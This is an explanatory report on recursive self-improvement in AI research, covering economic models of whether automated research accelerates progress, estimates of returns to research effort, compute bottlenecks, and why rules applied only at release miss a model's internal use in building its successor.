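# Recursive improvement in AI research and the control of deployed AI systems

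## The research loop and the use of finished systems

Recursive self-improvement in artificial intelligence is a feedback loop in which the capabilities of AI systems affect how fast AI systems improve. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now use their own models to write code and run experiments, and some of that work goes into building the next model. They also sell access to their models, so a finished system can work for customers or help build its successor.

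Deployment control means limits on who may use a finished system, for what, with which safeguards and under what monitoring. A developer might block requests for help with a cyberattack, or let only a few vetted partners try a new model. A government can require such limits by law. These measures manage the use of an existing system, but if AI speeds up AI research, a new system will soon replace it. Limits that suit one model may not suit the model it helps to build, and it does that work inside the developer, with no customer involved. Can developers and governments still manage the risk by controlling the systems in use, while the research carries on as before?

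In September 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had not yet found a safe way to reach "aligned, full RSI", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and "aligned" means acting as people intend.

### One round of the loop

The research loop is the cycle in which a developer tests ideas, trains a better model and uses that model in the next round. A hypothetical but plausible change, a form of attention that needs less compute, can illustrate each step.

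Current frontier models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Plain attention compares each token with every token before it, so a text of $n$ tokens needs about $n^2/2$ comparisons. Suppose a researcher, or a model working for one, notices that most of these comparisons contribute almost nothing and proposes a quick filter that picks the 2,000 most promising earlier tokens. Each token is then compared only with those. For a text of 100,000 tokens, this reduces the number of comparisons from 5 billion to 200 million, a saving of about a factor of 25 if the filter itself takes little compute.

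Next, someone has to write code that runs the method fast on real chips. This is hard because chips are best at large, regular blocks of arithmetic, and picking scattered tokens is irregular. The team then runs a small experiment, and many ideas fail at this stage. It trains two small models on the same data, one with the old attention and one with the new, and compares their errors.

An idea that does well in small tests is tried again in larger runs, because a result at one size may not hold at another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining (the main training run, on general text) has been 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times at frontier scale. If that is right, a small test can make a good idea look worse than it is, as well as make a bad one look better. These trials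 use a great deal of computing power. The same paper cites an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments.

The developer now adopts the method for final training. Suppose attention previously took 40 per cent of the training compute. Cutting that part by a factor of 25 reduces it to 1.6 per cent of the original total, while the other 60 per cent is unchanged, so training now takes 61.6 per cent of the compute it did before. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By this measure, efficiency has risen by a factor of about 1.6, far less than 25. A developer will often use the saved compute to train a stronger model instead of reducing the total.

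Researchers then test what the new model can do and what harm it could do, and set it to work on the next idea. The attention change now feeds back in two ways. The new model may be better at research, because its training went further on the same budget. It also needs less compute to run on long inputs, such as a codebase or a month of experiment logs, so the same chips can run more copies of it. The next round can't get the same gain from attention again, because attention now takes under 3 per cent of the training compute, and eliminating even that would barely reduce the total.

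Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test that is a small version of this loop. Anthropic gives its model, Claude, code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The test differs greatly from the full loop because people set the goal and the measure of success beforehand. In the full loop, someone must also decide which ideas are worth running on the available chips. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than skilled people at choosing goals.

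### Software and hardware

The attention method is a change of architecture, meaning the layout of computations inside the model. Other software improvements leave the architecture alone. A better rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers during training raises training efficiency. Inference efficiency is about the cost of running the model afterwards, for instance by storing its numbers at lower precision. Post-training is the further teaching that follows the main run, on worked tasks, human ratings or problems with checkable answers. And a developer can improve the data: throw out junk, change the mixture, generate new exercises. (Algorithmic efficiency, as defined above, counts training compute only, so a pure gain in inference efficiency does not register in it, though it does put more AI researchers on the same chips.)

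These gains accumulate. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on its basic measure of prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

AI will probably not help all parts of AI research equally. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger boosts where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, than in architecture, where it takes many. They base this on reasoning from first principles, not measurement. Some of the work that is easy to check also has limited room for improvement. If the low-level code already gets 50 per cent of what a chip can deliver, better code can at most double that.

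A developer can adopt a software improvement by changing files, and a gain in inference efficiency needs no new training run. More computing power, however, requires chip factories, data centres and electricity. It has still grown quickly, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3.3 times a year for the total supply of chips. But that growth comes from spending and construction, so a model's good idea about chip design does not immediately produce more chips. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, grid expansion and the bandwidth of connections between machines among the factors that could end up determining the pace of progress.

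### Internal deployment and release

Deployment is putting a trained system to use on real work, wherever that happens. Internal deployment is use by the system's own developer, including for AI research. Release makes the system available to outsiders, whether a few partners or the public. People often say "deployed" when they mean "released", and the slip hides the period that matters most here. An invented timeline shows it:

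| Month | Inside the developer | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| January | Final training ends; researchers start giving the model experiments | No access |
| February to April | The model works on its successor while another team tests it for dangerous abilities | No access |
| May | The successor's design already contains changes the model found | A few partners get access |
| July | Final training of the successor begins | The public gets access |

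In this example, the model does four months of research before any outsider uses it. A rule that applies only at release would take effect in May, when the successor's design is already well advanced.

In real cases, too, staff get a model before its release, though the published dates are patchy. Anthropic's chart of code written per employee marks staff access to its model Claude Mythos Preview and, later, the model's release. The evidence for OpenAI is indirect. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, drew attention to a chart of the company's spending on AI per researcher, which stayed at around 150 to 165 into July 2026 and then rose to roughly 600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had just received the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced that this release began on 3 September, so if Willison is right, staff had the model five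 or six weeks earlier. His guess rests on one curve, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. The gap has no fixed limit, however, because a developer that postpones or cancels a release can keep using the model.

Another proposal on Willison's weblog would reverse the usual arrangement by having the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everybody else would get access. The claim that the frontier would then stand still by definition seems hasty, since a rival could use the model to overtake its maker, and the ban would then move to the rival. Still, the proposal shows that a model's use in research can be controlled separately from its release.

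### From Good's machine to an automated laboratory

The British mathematician Irving John Good made the classic argument about recursive improvement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to explain to people how they can control it. Quotations tend to omit this condition, but the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more probable than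 not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Good's conclusion that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs a further premise about how much each gain in ability adds to the power to make the next. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some scale of ability designs a successor that scores 150, and each later gain is half the one before, so the scores rise to 175, then 187.5, then 193.75. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but the scores never reach 200. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied such a premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reprints it among some thirty rival formulations. The thesis may be true, but it does not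 follow from the machine's being cleverer than people. Cunningham and colleagues give two ways it could fail: ideas may become harder to find, or the loop may run short of some input that intelligence cannot replace.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in work from 2001 and 2008, and may have coined it. He pictured a "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes as a program that improves itself by rewriting its own source code without human intervention. His *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) describes an AI that is asked to invent a better algorithm for storing memories than the one it uses. It does so, then swaps the new algorithm into its own code, so that the product of its thinking becomes part of what does the thinking. Yudkowsky considered this different in kind from humans inventing agriculture or science,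 which left the brain as it was.

Yudkowsky expected recursive improvement either to go very fast, over weeks or hours, or to stop. He gave the example of a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), which can optimise itself once, to run perhaps 50 per cent faster, but then never improves again. He also cited Eurisko, an early AI program that modified some of its own rules of thumb, made a few further modifications and then stalled.

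In a companion essay, Yudkowsky proposed a test for whether a loop is strong. Intel's engineers already used computers to design chips, so he imagined giving them computers from ten years in the future and asked how much sooner the next generation of chips would arrive. He guessed that a doubling would take seventeen months instead of eighteen, which would mean the loop exists but is weak. The economist Robin Hanson objected that nothing in this test distinguished a "tremendous" effect from a "fractional" one. His objection was fair, and later economic models address it by putting a number on each link in the loop.

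The idea of a self-rewriting program has held up less well than the test. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) suspected that the code of a working AI would be fairly small and that the mind itself would come out of a learning process, which is close to what happened. A present-day model consists mostly of numbers set by training, and there is no known way for people or models to improve it by editing those numbers one by one. An AI can instead work on the code, data and experiments that produce the next model. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this the easy version. In the hard version, an AI rebuilds itself while keeping the same memories and goals.

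The later literature describes AI taking over a whole research process. Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2021 of systems that automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set the threshold at AI that can do the job of any remote research worker at a leading AI company. This shift matters for control because nobody has time to intervene when a program rewrites itself in memory, whereas a company's research loop needs chips, a budget and a decision to start the next run.

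### Three meanings of one term

People in the current debate use "recursive self-improvement" in at least three senses. Two of the people who wrote the economics paper distinguish these senses in a research note for METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of frontier models.

In the loosest sense, any feedback from AI to AI development counts as recursive improvement. The note places the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk in this group. Musk said in March 2026 that "every successive model is built by the one before it" at his company xAI, but granted that the process was not yet fully automated. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next.

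A stricter sense of recursive improvement requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. METR's note cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as someone who uses the term this way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses a similar sense when it describes a "compounding feedback loop", but it is vaguer about how strong the feedback must be.

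The third sense is full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for this sense and add, "We are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied it in the loosest sense, to Anthropic's report of early signs that AI was speeding up AI research. A reader of both could reasonably think they disagreed about whether the process had begun. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI companies compounds.

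Either acceleration or autonomy can occur without the other. People might still choose every research direction while AI does the rest fast enough for progress to accelerate. Or a fully autonomous system might build its successor, and that one the next, with gains that shrink each time, as in the series that never reached 200. So evidence that AI does a large share of the work is not enough to establish whether progress will accelerate.

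Cunningham and colleagues avoid the contested term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even though outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stay fixed. From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for feedback of any strength. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" as these economists do, and refers to full autonomy by that name. "Intelligence explosion" here means years of AI progress compressed into months or less, although Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.

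## When improvements compound

Each gain in the efficiency of AI systems lets the developer run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips. It also uses up an idea, usually one of the easier ones, so the next gain tends to be harder to find. Progress speeds up if the added research capacity more than makes up for this difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't. Economists had an equation for this trade-off long before anyone applied it to AI.

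### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. For AI research it becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, counted from 1 today, and $L$ is research labour, roughly the number of researchers. The left-hand side is the amount of efficiency that research adds per unit of time. (A constant on the right would set the units, but it makes no difference to the argument.)

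The exponent $\lambda$ describes the effect of adding researchers at a given moment. Doubling their number multiplies the rate of improvement by $2^{\lambda}$. The rate doubles if $\lambda$ is 1, but rises by only about 40% if $\lambda$ is 0.5, because some researchers try the same ideas or have to wait for each other's results.

The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder ideas get as efficiency rises. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate, the percentage gain per unit of time:

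$$g_A = \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses this form. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 0, a fixed staff produces the same percentage gain every year, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. When $\beta$ is 1, the growth rate halves with each doubling, so a team that needs 4.5 months for the first doubling needs 9 for the second and 18 for the third. A negative $\beta$ would mean each discovery makes the next one easier.

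In most fields that economists have studied, ideas do get harder to find. More and more researchers have had to work on computer hardware, agriculture and drug development just to keep progress at the same rate. Suppose a field manages to keep its growth rate steady by hiring. Growth in $L^{\lambda}$ must then exactly offset growth in $A^{\beta}$, so $\lambda g_L = \beta g_A$, where $g_L$ is the growth rate of research labour. Rearranging gives

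$$\frac{g_A}{g_L} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = r$$

This ratio, $r$, is the returns to research effort. Doubling the number of researchers eventually doubles efficiency if $r$ is 1 and quadruples it if $r$ is 2. The definition doesn't depend on AI doing research, so economists can try to estimate $r$ from decades when people did all of it.

### Letting AI supply the labour

In Jones's model, $L$ is set from outside the model, because people decide how many researchers to hire. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if AI systems do all the research instead. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

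They consider two ways in which $L$ could then depend on $A$. If inference efficiency doubles, each AI researcher costs half as much to run, so the same chips run twice as many. If training efficiency doubles, the developer gets a more capable model from the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers doubles in this case too, though they call the assumption "potentially questionable". Both cases give $L = kA$ for some constant $k$. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

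$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}(kA)^{\lambda} = cA^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad g_A = cA^{\lambda-\beta}$$

with $c = k^{\lambda}$. A doubling of efficiency doubles the research force, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$. The same doubling makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. Growth therefore speeds up when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, or in other words when $r$ is above 1. It stays constant when they are equal and slows when $\lambda$ is smaller.

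An automated research force could grow much faster than a human one. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. If a developer's AI workforce grew at those rates, it would expand a hundredfold in about two years at the slowest rate and eight months at the fastest. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in price, so growth from software improvements alone would be slower.

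### The core feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition without treating efficiency and the number of researchers as interchangeable. They draw the research process as a network and give each link an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent.

The simplest version has two loops. In the self-feedback loop, current efficiency makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the core feedback loop, efficiency raises capability, and capability raises the rate of improvement. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1 per cent increase in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.3 per cent, the core loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

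Progress accelerates by itself when the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\dot A$ is $dA/dt$, $C$ is capability, and each $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of its first subscript with respect to its second. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is $\dot A$ divided by $A$. If one per cent more efficiency raised $\dot A$ by exactly one per cent, the growth rate would stay the same, so growth speeds up only if $\dot A$ rises by more than one per cent.

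In the Jones equation, the self-feedback is $1-\beta$, the exponent on $A$. If AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to efficiency, the core loop has strength $\lambda$. The condition becomes $1-\beta+\lambda > 1$, which is again $\lambda > \beta$.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil and colleagues, and Eth and Davidson's 2025 study of automated AI research, for the finding that the self-feedback in software has historically been below 1. Software progress therefore does not accelerate on its own, and in this version the case for an explosion depends on the core loop. That loop is weaker than $\lambda$ while people still do part of the research, and in a rough calibration for 2026 Cunningham and colleagues put its strength below the threshold.

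The core loop only requires models to be good at AI research. A developer's models could quickly get better at finding algorithmic gains but improve far more slowly at other work, for instance because good training data for that work is scarce. Outsiders who judge progress by how useful released products are might then notice the acceleration late.

Toby Ord, who has also written about the dynamics of intelligence explosions, uses $r$ for the sum $1+\lambda-\beta$ rather than the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. Both exceed 1 when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, but their values generally differ. With $\lambda$ at 0.7 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the sum is 1.2.

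### A loop that speeds up and one that fades

Chan and colleagues work through an example with $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

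In a loop with $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1.0$, by comparison, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by $2^{-0.2}$, about 0.87, so the next doubling takes about 15 per cent longer.

| Doubling | Length if λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (months) | Total | Length if λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 (months) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
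| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

In the first case, efficiency doubles about eight and a half times in 17 months, and growth is then ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of software progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the second case, efficiency doubles a little over three times in the same 17 months, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

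Even so, efficiency in the fading loop grows without limit, roughly as the fifth power of time. A human staff of fixed size facing the same $\beta$ of 1 would be far slower, needing about 190 years for nine doublings if the first took 4.5 months. So automation can still make a large difference when $r$ is below 1, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

The 17-month figure depends on more than $r$, which nobody knows precisely. It also depends on the starting pace. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, which is a doubling every 7.6 months. At that starting pace, the same exponents take about 29 months to produce a tenfold speed-up. The timing also depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, while $r$ is their ratio. If both exponents are halved, to 0.70 and 0.505, $r$ stays at about 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up takes 32 months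 from a first doubling of 4.5 months. Efficiency must rise about 130,000-fold by then, compared with about 370-fold in the original example. A loop that needs so much more improvement is much more likely to reach some limit first.

"Ten times faster" also refers to software alone. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, simulates progress after AI has automated AI research, with compute held constant and research labour proportional to the level of software. Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If so, a tenfold speed-up in software with no growth in compute would make AI as a whole progress five times as fast as today, so a year's progress would take about ten weeks.

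If the equation held indefinitely, efficiency in the first case would become infinite after about 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues say this cannot happen, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The tenfold speed-up therefore occurs close to the point where the equation breaks down.

### Estimating r from the past

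The main estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models because these fields already had estimates of how fast software had improved. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research input, identifying each field's papers by their subject labels in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. For example, they counted papers as language model research if OpenAlex listed them under both natural language processing and deep learning. Chan and colleagues describe the same proxy as the number of unique authors.

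Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate of software quality for each field, rather than a yearly record to compare with the paper counts, so they used a Bayesian method that Erdil and colleagues had developed. The method starts from a broad range of possible values for the exponents, chosen so that ordinary exponential growth is the typical outcome, and narrows the range to fit the data. With so little data on output, the starting range must still influence the result.

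The central estimates of $r$ lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Their 90 per cent credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 90 per cent probability, if the statistical model is right) runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. Taken at face value, these results favour acceleration, but in those two fields $r$ could plausibly be below 1, in which case the loop would fade.

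Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that didn't rely on papers. They estimated from data on OpenAI that, after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, and assumed that efficiency grew threefold a year. Research input then also grew about threefold a year, so $r$ is about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues get a similar $r$ of 1, because they put the growth of both efficiency and total research effort at threefold a year.

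So the estimate of $r$ falls from well above 1 to just below it when the measure of input changes from papers to a laboratory's staff and chips. Changing the measure of output moves it as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates, 3.5 times and 10 times a year, for efficiency growth across the whole development process, including post-training. Because these are compound rates, we divide their logarithms by the logarithm of the same threefold growth in research effort, which gives an $r$ of about 1.1 and 2.1 respectively.

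Erdil and colleagues are sceptical of the whole exercise behind these numbers. They point out that any serious measure of research input should at least explain progress better than assuming that input has no effect ($\lambda = 0$), but they say that often no available measure does so by a significant margin. For a better record of output, they turned to Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose progress they could track from 2013 to 2024. Its efficiency rose unevenly and jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. If progress in language models came in similar jumps, an average growth rate would hide them.

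The estimate of $\lambda$ is another reason to doubt the separate exponents. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill concede that values above 1 are unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent. Erdil and colleagues cite a survey of earlier estimates from other fields that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, whereas a value of 1.40 implies increasing returns.

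The problem gets worse for very large workforces. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model needs roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so if models reached expert level at today's running costs, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. But even if the research force grew only a thousandfold, from thousands to millions, research would go almost 16,000 times as fast with $\lambda$ at 1.40. The first doubling would then take about twelve minutes instead of 4.5 months, which is too short to finish a serious experiment. Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting their example from today's pace, which in effect leaves out the initial jump in labour.

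Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative equation by the economist Phil Trammell that would prevent such jumps, because the present level of software limits how much a sudden influx of researchers can add. This equation is more plausible but harder to estimate.

### Which way the errors push

The historical estimates are probably too high for this purpose because, in the years they cover, developers were buying many more chips as well as hiring. More compute let researchers run more and larger experiments, and an estimate that leaves compute out attributes the results to the researchers alone.

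Some improvements also bring large gains only in large training runs. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, for example, brings relatively small gains at low levels of training compute. If compute stopped growing, future improvements of that kind might bring smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to grow, and might find different ones if it stopped.

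Ho and Whitfill show that if compute accounts for two thirds of research input and stays fixed while labour grows, the relevant figure is one third of $r$. This reduction brings all their estimates below 1, even the 1.9 for language models. Chan and colleagues note that $r$ for labour alone must be lower than $r$ for all inputs together, but their 17-month example uses Ho and Whitfill's figures without the reduction, on the stated condition that no other bottleneck appears. That condition determines whether the estimates are above or below 1.

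Counting papers could make the estimate of $r$ too high or too low. The count for language models leaves out work in other fields that helped them. For example, transformers use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and the idea owes much to computer vision. The effect on the estimate depends on how fast the missing research grew. Suppose efficiency doubled 12 times while the measured input doubled 10 times, giving an estimated $r$ of 1.2. The true $r$ would be 1.5 if a fuller count of research had doubled only 8 times, and 1 if it had doubled 12 times.

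Ho and Whitfill think the first kind of correction is more likely for their estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute. Both have probably grown more slowly in universities than at AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth of input and raise $r$. As a counterargument, they say that ideas from outside the companies may contribute less to frontier models, since nobody knows whether they work at that scale until someone with enough compute tries them.

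Most estimates of $r$ are probably too low because they count only improvements in pretraining. Developers have also made models much better through further training and by giving them tools. Including those gains raises measured output, but the correction must also include any research effort behind them that the input measure missed. The size of the correction is uncertain, since the two estimates for the whole development process are 3.5 and 10 times a year.

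The last difficulty is the assumption that a gain in training efficiency raises the effective number of researchers in proportion. Suppose the effective number of researchers grows as $A^m$ instead of $A$. The condition for acceleration becomes $m\lambda > \beta$, or $mr > 1$. With $r$ at 1.39, $m$ must be above 0.72, so each doubling of training efficiency must add at least 65 per cent to the effective research force, and nobody has measured how much it adds.

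It could be much more than 65 per cent. Chan and colleagues observe that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case a smarter model adds more than extra copies would. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little. But they also note that research output measured as intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so using that measure would lower $r$. Using inference efficiency avoids part of the problem, because lower running costs directly allow more copies of the same researcher. However, existing estimates of $r$ for AI research use training efficiency, and the returns may differ between the two.

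The historical evidence doesn't settle whether $r$ is above 1. The estimates that most clearly favour acceleration don't account for fixed compute, and Ho and Whitfill's simple adjustment for it is large enough to reverse the result. That adjustment assumes that compute will remain as important as its share of past budgets suggests.

### Why acceleration must end

Whatever $r$ is today, it must eventually fall below 1. A computation needs some minimum amount of arithmetic and energy, so efficiency can't rise forever. As a field approaches its limits, each further gain takes more research, which in the Jones equation means a rising $\beta$.

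Parts of the process will reach their limits earlier. In the attention example, a one per cent gain in the efficiency of attention would have raised overall efficiency by about 0.4 per cent before the change, but raises it by less than 0.03 per cent afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI can produce what they call a growth spurt when it helps with some parts of model training more than others. The parts that AI improves come to need few resources, the other parts take up most of the total, and the acceleration dies out unless AI learns to improve those as well.

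A spurt could still change a great deal. Suppose the first five doublings follow Chan and colleagues' example, and $r$ then falls below 1, so that every later doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before. The acceleration lasts only 14 months, but the doublings are by then so short that they take another 19 months to return to about 4.5 months each. Efficiency rises about 4,000-fold in those 33 months, compared with about 170-fold at a constant 4.5 months per doubling.

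How far a real spurt could go depends on how much room for improvement is left when it begins, which is also unknown. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, more than the 370-fold gain in Chan and colleagues' example. But that fall took seven years, and developers were also adding compute during that time. A loop running on software alone would not have that growth in compute.

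## What can stall the loop

A loop that runs on software alone adds AI researchers in every round but no chips. The new researchers have to share the existing computing power, learn from existing data and wait for people to do the work that AI can't. When Ho and Whitfill adjusted for fixed compute, they assumed that extra labour can only partly make up for missing chips, and all their estimates of $r$ fell below 1. Much of the disagreement about self-sustaining acceleration is over whether that assumption understates or overstates how well labour can replace chips.

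### What developers use their chips for

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10 per cent of this went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, basic research, models that OpenAI never released, and synthetic data (training examples that a model generates).

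The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion, and added this to the $3 billion for training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two. It then estimated the cost of the final runs from the likely number of chips, the length of the runs and the market rental price.

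In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took about 23 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. Most of the spending went to other work even though these companies can copy some of what works at the frontier, which might be expected to reduce their need for experiments. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

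### How far labour can replace compute

An AI researcher who has no spare chips can still think harder about which experiment to run. The elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$ (sigma), measures how easily researchers' work and compute can replace each other. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use $\sigma$ per cent more compute per researcher. A large $\sigma$ means the company can easily swap one for the other, while a $\sigma$ of zero means it needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

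The standard formula, with equal weights on experimental compute $E$ and research labour $L$, is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $F$ is research effort, which takes the place of labour in the Jones equation. (At $\sigma = 1$ the formula breaks down, and its limit is $\sqrt{EL}$.) Set $E$ and $L$ to 1 today, so that $F$ is also 1, then raise labour to 100 and leave compute alone.

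If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and effort becomes $1/(0.5 + 0.005)$, or about 2. If $\sigma$ is 1, effort is $\sqrt{100}$, or 10. If $\sigma$ is 2, the exponent is a half, and effort is $(0.5 + 5)^2$, or about 30. The gap widens as labour grows:

| Labour multiplied by | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
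| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With $\sigma$ at 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many AI researchers the developer runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for acceleration in a loop where AI does all the research and only software improves. If $\sigma$ is above 1, research can eventually rely almost entirely on labour, and the condition is still that $r$ exceeds 1. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, $r$ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill's adjustment is this case with a labour weight of one third.

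If $\sigma$ is below 1, effort has an upper limit. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves ($\beta$ is negative). Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed-size human staff could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Whether $\sigma$ is above or below 1 matters less over a few years than in the long run. With equal weights and $\sigma$ at 0.9, a hundredfold rise in labour still raises effort about 7.5 times, and effort can reach at most about 500 times today's level. Automation could then speed up research a great deal, though the speed-up would not compound forever. At $\sigma = 0.5$, automation would have little effect.

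### Two estimates from the same records

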